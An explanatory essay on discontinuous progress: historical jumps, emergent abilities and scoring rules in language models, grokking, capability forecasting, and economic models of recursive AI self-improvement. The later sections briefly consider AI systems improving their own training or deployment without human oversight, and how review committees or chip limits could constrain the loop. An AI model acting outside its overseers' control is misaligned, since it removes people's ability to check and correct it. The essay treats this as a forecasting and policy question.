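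The atomic bomb did not clearly make explosions cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that building one of the early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. Including development, the average for the first nine bombs was about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to nuclear weapons, since the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, someone who tracked only the cost of explosive energy might have seen no jump in 1945. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* recommends looking for smooth measures like this one because they are easier to forecast. That is sensible for budgeting, but this measure would have missed the most important change, that a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

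### Crossing the Atlantic by air

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic came from steady progress, though it looks like another leap. The Wright brothers tested gliders for three seasons before their first powered flight in 1903. Several eminent scientists at the time doubted that people would ever build a practical flying machine, but those who followed the glider tests had better evidence. The first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, similar to that of a fast ocean liner a few years later, and could fly only a few hundred feet.

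Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range. Until their range reached about 1,600 miles, their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic, which ships still held. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes showed up in the record all at once. The airspeed record itself had only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

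Intercontinental missiles are a clearer example of the same pattern. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile that coasts across the Atlantic must travel at about 7,000 knots, so the first one to do so had to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone who watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted this jump. People could have foreseen both jumps, but only by tracking the new technology before it held any records.

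### AlexNet, chess and Go

AlexNet, a neural network that entered the 2012 ImageNet competition for labeling photographs, is often treated as the arrival of modern AI. The competition's best error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to about 26% in 2011. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%. At the previous year's pace, that improvement would have taken more than four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it four years ahead using the logarithm of the error rate, and six using its inverse.

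AI Impacts concludes that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years. This is correct, but on the simplest measure it was almost guaranteed, because errors would have reached zero in about eleven years at the old rate, and even a perfect program could have been only about ten years ahead. Two years of earlier results are also too few to establish a normal rate of progress. The data support the smaller claim that AlexNet achieved several years of progress at once on a task where it still made many mistakes. A careful human labeller had an error rate of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

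Chess has a much longer record, and the rating of the best program never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. Progress was so smooth that a program only four years ahead in 2008 stands out on a graph of the ratings. Chess programs went from weaker than the best humans to far stronger during this period, so AI can overtake people without any break in its own trend.

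AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised many experts, but their surprise doesn't show that it was ahead of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* reports that AI Impacts once listed Go as a particularly important case to check, but Go is not among the paper's 38 trends. The proposed test would use Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses, and adjust them for the hardware each program used. The adjustment matters because a program may be stronger only because it runs on far more computers. In that case, Lee Sedol would still have faced a sudden jump in strength, but the cause would be a sudden increase in spending, which someone who knew DeepMind's budget could have foreseen.

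### Which causes of jumps does AI share?

New physical principles helped cause the jumps in explosives and superconductors. AI has no known counterpart to the energy gap between TNT and uranium. New algorithms could play a similar role, but the most famous example, AlexNet, belonged to a family of networks that researchers had been developing since at least the 1990s. A new principle also doesn't always produce a jump. Jet engines barely moved the land speed record above its long-run trend at first, although they increased its rate of growth from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. But the superconductor case is a reason not to be too confident in current theory. Physicists had thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and YBCO superconducts at three times that temperature.

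A sudden increase in AI spending is possible, but it would have to be enormous to have the effect of the Manhattan Project. Many companies already compete to improve AI, and competition tends to use up easy gains as soon as they appear, which is one reason to expect fairly smooth progress on the measures developers care about most. A single developer could still train a model on a much larger scale than its rivals, and it would know in advance that it was doing so.

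The threshold that delayed transatlantic flight seems the closest match for AI. Suppose an AI system can draft a contract in one minute that takes a lawyer five hours, but makes so many errors that the lawyer has to start again. A usable contract still takes five hours. Once errors become rare enough for the firm to trust the draft, a usable contract takes one minute. That is a 300-fold jump in speed, even if the system's accuracy improved only slightly that year. Someone tracking the error rate would have predicted the jump if they also knew how many errors the firm would accept.

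## Do new abilities appear suddenly as AI models grow?

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. When developers increase a model's size, data and compute together, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Even so, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion.

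These facts are compatible because any one skill affects only a tiny share of the tokens a model predicts. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1 as the model learns to add. The average loss then falls by about 0.00003, far too little to see on the curve.

Ganguli and colleagues also argue that predictable loss makes a larger model a safer investment, so companies build such models even though they can't foresee which particular skills the models will have.

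Much of the evidence on this question comes from models that today's systems far surpass, such as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Those results are now useful mainly for what they show about how skills appear.

### Thresholds of scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance.

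One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing gets half the answers right. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better even at their largest sizes, which took up to about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM with about five times as many operations (2.5 × 10²⁴), and it scored above chance without the major changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. The lack of improvement in smaller models was therefore poor evidence that the existing method couldn't work.

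The word "threshold" suggests more precision than these data provide. The PaLM model that succeeded had 540 billion parameters, and the next-largest had 62 billion. Nobody knows how models between those sizes would have scored, so a gradual rise over that range would look the same on the graph as a sudden jump. The threshold also differs between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to succeed at about 2 × 10²² operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues note that better data could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

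They also considered whether the scoring method made abilities seem to appear suddenly. On six of the tasks, small models assigned higher probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made the scoring explanation precise. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and the answer counts only if all *L* tokens are right. The model's score is then *p* to the power *L*, and the same formula applies to a task with *L* steps.

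| Accuracy per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% lifts success on the 50-step task from about 0.5% to 60%. The skill seems to appear almost from nothing if researchers score only finished tasks, but scoring each step shows errors falling from one in ten to one in a hundred, which may have taken several generations of models.

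A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing every problem on a 100-problem test, so its developers might conclude that it lacks the skill entirely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. Accuracy jumped with scale, but when they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the same outputs improved smoothly. When they added more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the second rule with one that uses the probability the model gives each option. They also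 created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two rules. If most did, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the rules had no effect. The arithmetic and LaMDA results are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed only the scoring.

### Is the jump still real?

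Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish two properties of emergent abilities, sharpness and unpredictability. Their argument works much better against unpredictability. If someone needs all 50 steps to be right, the rise in success from 0.5% to 60% is a real change in what the model can do for them, even if per-step accuracy improved smoothly. A company can't use software that transfers money to the wrong account after 49 correct steps, and a hacker who fails at the last step hasn't broken in. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the outcome policymakers care about may be all-or-nothing.

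The smoother measure can also be a poor guide to the skill. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724. Counting wrong tokens treats this as nearly right, although the answer is off by 7,000. The paper also points out that the curves with more test data look smooth partly because their vertical axis is logarithmic, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. This is a fair criticism of the word "mirage", but it doesn't undermine the prediction. If the success rate is *p* to the power *L*, a logarithmic axis is the right choice for extrapolation because the logarithm of the success rate is *L* times the logarithm of *p*.

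Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. Wei and colleagues saw sharp improvements on a few tasks that gave partial credit, including one on the periodic table. Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the right answer and still found a jump on two multiple-choice tests, one of common sense and the other, MMLU, covering 57 subjects including history and law. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Du and colleagues tested models of three sizes with two continuous measures and also found that the jumps persisted.

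*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% gets the question right if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 40%. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to know how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options change with scale.

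Perhaps the clearest case of a real threshold comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained models on a mixture of ordinary web text and made-up biographies. A model began to learn the biographies only when they exceeded a critical share of the mixture. Below that share, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Berti and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model that can't store everything learns first whatever reduces its loss most, and rare facts come last. The threshold appeared in the loss itself, so strict scoring can't explain it. A developer could therefore trigger a jump by slightly changing the data, without making the model bigger.

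In a much broader survey, however, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They analysed results for 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. According to Berti and colleagues, performance rose gradually or in waves, and on some of the harder benchmarks it declined among the largest models. This is good evidence that there is no single size at which all models acquire a skill. It is weaker evidence about individual models, because if each family jumped at a different size, the average over thousands of models would still be smooth.

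### The luck of the training run

Training begins with random parameter values and presents the data in a random order. Developers usually train only one model at each large size because of the cost, so they rarely learn how much this randomness affects the result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

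As the models grew, both the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs rose fairly smoothly. But a graph with one model per size could show either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on luck. Suppose the chance that a model acquires a skill rises steadily over five successive sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success.

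The split also appeared in language models. Zhao and colleagues took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its final layers with random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models failed. At 10%, some scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all scored around that level or higher. The experiment mostly tested whether the models learned to answer multiple-choice questions, a much simpler skill than recalling the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. However, the two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so accuracy scoring alone doesn't explain the split.

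The odds themselves changed abruptly at one point in the addition experiment. No model below a certain size succeeded, but some models at that size did. Most runs succeeded only at a much larger size. A developer who trains one model and sees it fail therefore can't conclude that models of that size are incapable of the skill.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness within training. They used Pythia, a set of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. This skill appeared at very different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models tended to learn the skill earlier.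 In each successful run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

The researchers traced the jump to *attention patterns*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. To continue a repeated sequence, a model has to look back to the last time the current token appeared and copy what came after it. When the researchers inserted the attention patterns from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it, the earlier version recovered most of the skill. This is strong evidence that the change in attention patterns caused the jump, at least for simple tasks in models with at most 410 million parameters.

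These results resemble the chance escapes in tipping-point theory, where an observer can estimate how likely an escape is but not when it will happen. A useful forecast gives the probability that a model of a given size will have the skill, but a developer who trains only one model of each size has very little data to estimate it.

### Grokking

The most dramatic change within a single training run is *grokking*. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial problems such as arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. With continued training, long after there seemed to be nothing left to learn, their performance on new examples rose from chance to perfect.

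Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks was doing. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To combine the rotations, a network can use the standard identity

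cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* · cos *b* − sin *a* · sin *b*

Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had developed at each point in training, and they found three phases. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the part that performs the rotations, and finally removed the memorised answers. Performance on new examples stayed poor during the second phase because the memorised answers still dominated the output. The sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual internal change.

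*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises an explanation from Varma and colleagues for why a network would replace memorised answers that already work. Many training methods penalise large parameter values, and the general method gets the same answers with smaller values, so it gradually replaces memorisation. Varma and colleagues used this explanation to correctly predict a new effect called "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general method and goes back to memorisation.

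The delay depends heavily on how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic problems where others had first observed it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they did this by controlling the size of the parameters at the start of training. So learning a skill doesn't have to involve a long plateau followed by a jump.

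### What an internal warning would require

Grokking offers some hope of a warning, because it shows that measures of a model's internal workings can reveal a skill forming before any test detects it. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the model. Nanda and colleagues knew to look for rotations only because they had studied a network that had already learned to use them.

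To use this method before a skill appears, a developer would have to know which skill to look for, what mechanism produces it, and how to recognise that mechanism when it is only partly formed. They would also need reason to believe that the new model will use the same mechanism as an earlier one. This is realistic when a smaller model already has the skill, since researchers could study that model and then monitor the larger one. If no model has yet acquired a dangerous skill, researchers have no finished mechanism to study. They might create one by training a small model on that skill alone, but a large model that learns the skill from general training could use a different mechanism.

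Not every jump has a long internal build-up. In the Pythia models, the attention patterns changed at about the same time as the skill appeared, so monitoring those patterns would have given little warning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces and the variety of its vocabulary. This is evidence that the models really reorganised, but because the measures jumped together, none of them would have given much warning of the others.

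A skill can also seem to appear suddenly because nobody had tried to use it before. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step greatly improved its performance on word problems, but only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A company could therefore test a model and conclude that it lacks a skill, only for a user to discover the right instructions a month later. Scaling laws and monitoring training wouldn't help much here, because the model didn't change.

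### Forecasting a model's skills before training it

The best-known successful forecast concerns GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Before training finished, it also recorded predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

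OpenAI's method fits the argument about scoring rules well. If success is *p* to the power *L*, then −log(success) is *L* times the loss per token. Loss changes smoothly as compute increases, so −log(success) should too, even where success itself seems to jump. OpenAI fitted a smooth curve to −log(success), averaged over groups of problems of similar difficulty.

OpenAI's forecast left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups. OpenAI shows the results for one group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reports that its predictions for four others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report gives no numerical error for any group. Leaving out the hardest problems matters most for this question, because the method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, and a new ability might emerge on problems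 they never solve.

One way to extend the method is to give small models many more attempts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a technique called PassUntil, which can detect very low success rates and lets researchers use small models to predict the chance of solving an individual problem. The number of attempts required limits this approach, though. A model with 90% accuracy per step needs about 200 attempts on average to complete a 50-step task once, and a model with 80% accuracy needs about 70,000.

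Snell and colleagues worked on the harder problem of predicting a skill in models that don't yet show it. They used *finetuning*, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of one task. A finetuned model begins to beat chance at an earlier stage of general training than an ordinary one, and earlier still with more examples. To predict when ordinary models would acquire the skill, the researchers measured how this starting point shifted as they reduced the number of examples, then extended the trend down to the handful that a user might put in a prompt.

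They fitted the trend using models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They could predict successfully up to 4.3 times ahead in compute for MMLU and 3.9 times for school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common sense.

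This is real progress, but it gives little warning. If a developer quadruples compute with each new model, a fourfold lead provides one generation of warning at best. The thousandfold lead of OpenAI's forecast would provide about five. A small error in predicted loss can also mean a large error in model size. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest version, which had 70 billion parameters. Reaching that loss would have required about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would correspond very roughly to a threefold error in size. The researchers had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the prediction on.

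The method also assumes that models with the same loss have the same skills. This often holds for models of different sizes trained on the same data, but *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with equal compute on different data perform differently. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching losses but very different skills. Because of random variation, a forecast fitted to one series of training runs might also be less accurate for another.

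Other recent work gives little reason to expect precise forecasts soon. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted curves like OpenAI's to the school mathematics problems. Replacing compute with separate terms for model size and data improved the overall fit, but the error was still comparatively large for the model with the most compute, which is closest to those a forecaster wants to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains why a good fit may not be enough. If a skill follows one pattern in small models and another in large ones, nobody can tell from the small models where the pattern changes. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

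### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Nearly all these experiments concern *pretraining*, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Newer "reasoning" models also undergo long *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results. The earlier findings apply only partly to these models.

The argument about scoring still applies because it depends on how many steps must be right, not on how the model learned them. Forecasts based on pretraining compute are much less reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can substantially change a model's performance without changing its pretraining compute. Two models at the same point on a scaling law can therefore have quite different skills.

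Some older evidence suggested that the later stage mattered little. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning. But that training used people's feedback mainly to make the model more helpful, so the result doesn't apply to models that practise solving hard problems. Sun and Wang's survey found no significant difference between models tuned by reinforcement learning and those tuned in other ways. However, it grouped many models under each label, so it provides little evidence about the most heavily trained ones.

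Reinforcement learning could make jumps sharper. Suppose a model is rewarded only for completing all 50 steps of a task. At 80% accuracy per step, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts and has almost nothing to learn from. At 90%, it succeeds about once in 200, and each success makes the next more likely. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning fails completely or works well. Developers can soften this effect by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier problems. Berti and colleagues also say that reasoning models shift during this training from carrying out procedures to planning strategically, which suggests that their skills may develop in stages.

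If this reasoning is right, a developer could get some warning by measuring how often a model succeeds at a task before reinforcement learning begins. A success rate of one in 200 would look like failure on most benchmarks, but it would give the developer good reason to expect the skill after further training.

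## Could AI research feed on itself and cross a threshold?

People still choose the scale and training methods of each new AI model, but AI systems do a growing share of the work. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion has roughly four steps:

1. People could build a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
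3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so an intelligence explosion would follow.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the fourth step needs another premise. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, the successor designs one that scores 5 points higher than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine builds a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

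The argument also works without its first premise. An AI system that is good at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the loop, and no program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a version in which AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure improve models together. It adds that a growing role for AI in research does not by itself show that the improvements are leading to further improvement.

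### When does each improvement speed up the next?

The missing premise concerns rates, so it helps to write it as an equation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists have adapted it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

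dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. λ, the return to research effort, is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes research about 52% faster. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A, and

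dA/dt = k · A^λ · A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k·A^(λ−β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger. The threshold is λ = β, where software improves by the same percentage every year.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. When λ − β is 0.2, this ratio is about 0.87, and infinitely many doublings take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. Taken literally, the model implies that the software would become infinitely good on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. They expect the model to stop matching reality before then, just as exponential growth stops describing a population once it is overcrowded. Even Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity, preferred an equation in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

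| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (first = 1) | Time for all doublings (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.986 | 9.4 | 73 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.02 | 1.014 | 10.7 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20.2 | no limit |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. Slightly above the threshold, they take 9.4 times as long as the first doubling, and slightly below it, 10.7 times as long. With imperfect measurements, the two cases would look almost the same for years, although in the model one ends in a singularity and the other in a slowdown. Even at 0.2, the second doubling takes only 13% less time than the first.

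The crossing is also likely to be gradual, because AI takes over research bit by bit. If people still do part of the work, so that a 1% improvement in software raises total research effort by only *a*%, the threshold becomes *a*λ = β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, growth begins to accelerate when *a* passes two-thirds. As AI takes on more tasks, *a* rises towards 1, and the growth rate doesn't have to jump when *a* passes two-thirds.

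Crossing the threshold could be hard to undo, even though this system, unlike a lake, has no resting state on either side. If a government halved the supply of chips after AI had taken over all the research, then with the same values of λ and β, research would slow by about a third. But it would still be accelerating, and it would regain its earlier speed after three more doublings of the software. To stop the acceleration, the government would have to keep cutting the supply or take AI off the research.

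### What the model leaves out

In this model, A measures efficiency, so Ord describes the result as more a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. A cleverer AI researcher might find ideas that a million ordinary ones would miss, so progress could be faster than the model implies. The other factors the model leaves out mostly slow progress.

The most disputed limit is compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers with the same chips as a thousand people would have far more ideas than they could test.

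How much this matters depends on how large the experiments need to be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at very large scales. But they already use small models to predict the loss of much larger ones, and AI might improve those methods. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open.

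Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress was greater at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the algorithm level or the compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100, raising the algorithm level from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They also offer a less restrictive explanation for the finding. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find different ones if that growth stopped.

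AI will probably speed up some parts of research more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further work on the cheap process can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and an observer could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

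Data could be a bottleneck in some fields but not others. Chan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has helped make up for a shortage of human data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research is partly like this, since an agent can change code and see whether training improves. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

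Each round of improvement also takes time, and training runs can last three months or more. Ord proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, there can be no mathematical singularity, no matter how much each round achieves, because only a finite number of rounds fits into a finite period. An early model by Ray Solomonoff avoids this limit by making the rounds shorter and shorter. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and faster machines halve the time for each one after that, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of real rounds could shrink towards zero.

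This rules out reaching infinity, but AI could still change suddenly. If each round added the square of the current level, starting from 1, the levels would be 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. With three-month rounds, AI would improve about 1,800-fold in a year. The jump from one model to the next would also grow each time. Slow rounds might therefore turn smooth acceleration into a series of sudden jumps, and Ord warns that larger jumps would leave society fewer chances to learn from moderately powerful systems.

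Human approval limits the number of rounds, as a long training run does. If a committee takes a month to review each model, there can be at most twelve rounds a year, even if AI makes training almost instant. The committee would also have to limit how much each model improves on the last, because the next model could still be much better even after a long wait. Ord mentions a cap on how much capability may increase per month, which would restrict the improvement directly.

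### How large are the returns to research?

Whether growth accelerates after full automation depends on the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. An explosion requires *r* to be above 1. Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but when software has been improving at a steady rate, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software and research effort both triple every year, *r* is 1.

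Neither growth rate is well known. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, the lowest estimate implies an *r* of about 0.4, which would mean a clear fizzle, and the highest implies about 2.1, which would mean a strong explosion.

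Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill at Epoch AI made the best-known direct estimates of *r*. Their central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

That timing is less certain than the claim that *r* is above 1, because the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. An *r* of 1.5 could mean that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, a difference of 0.2, or that λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, a difference of 0.1. In the simple model, if software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over, a difference of 0.5 makes progress ten times as fast after about 1.6 years. With a difference of 0.2, this takes about four years and requires software to become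 100,000 times as efficient. Researchers might run out of improvements to find long before then.

At Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a conclusion similar to Ho and Whitfill's. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their view that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In a later paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled a mix of human and AI researchers in which AI's share rises as it becomes more efficient.

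Sceptics can point out that farming, computer chips and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. This doesn't refute an intelligence explosion, because better AI, unlike better crops, could do the research needed for further improvement. But it does show that β is normally above zero, so AI labour would have to grow quickly just to keep progress steady. Adding researchers may also help less than it seems. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on how much research people or machines can do in parallel could delay a singularity even after research is automated. In the model, this would mean a low λ.

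More data may not settle the matter soon. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same new evidence differently.

### Has the loop begun to sustain itself?

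Makrehchi suggests that AI systems materially improving their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight would be a sign of discontinuity. In the growth model, however, the loop can accelerate even when people supervise it closely, and it fizzles with or without oversight if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. To estimate how close AI is to this, they multiply the strengths of three effects: research effort on algorithm quality, algorithm quality on model capability, and model capability on research effort.

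For the first link they use an *r* of 1, since algorithms and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so one extra point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. With an *r* of 1, keeping algorithms improving at the same rate after such a gain takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research more than 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

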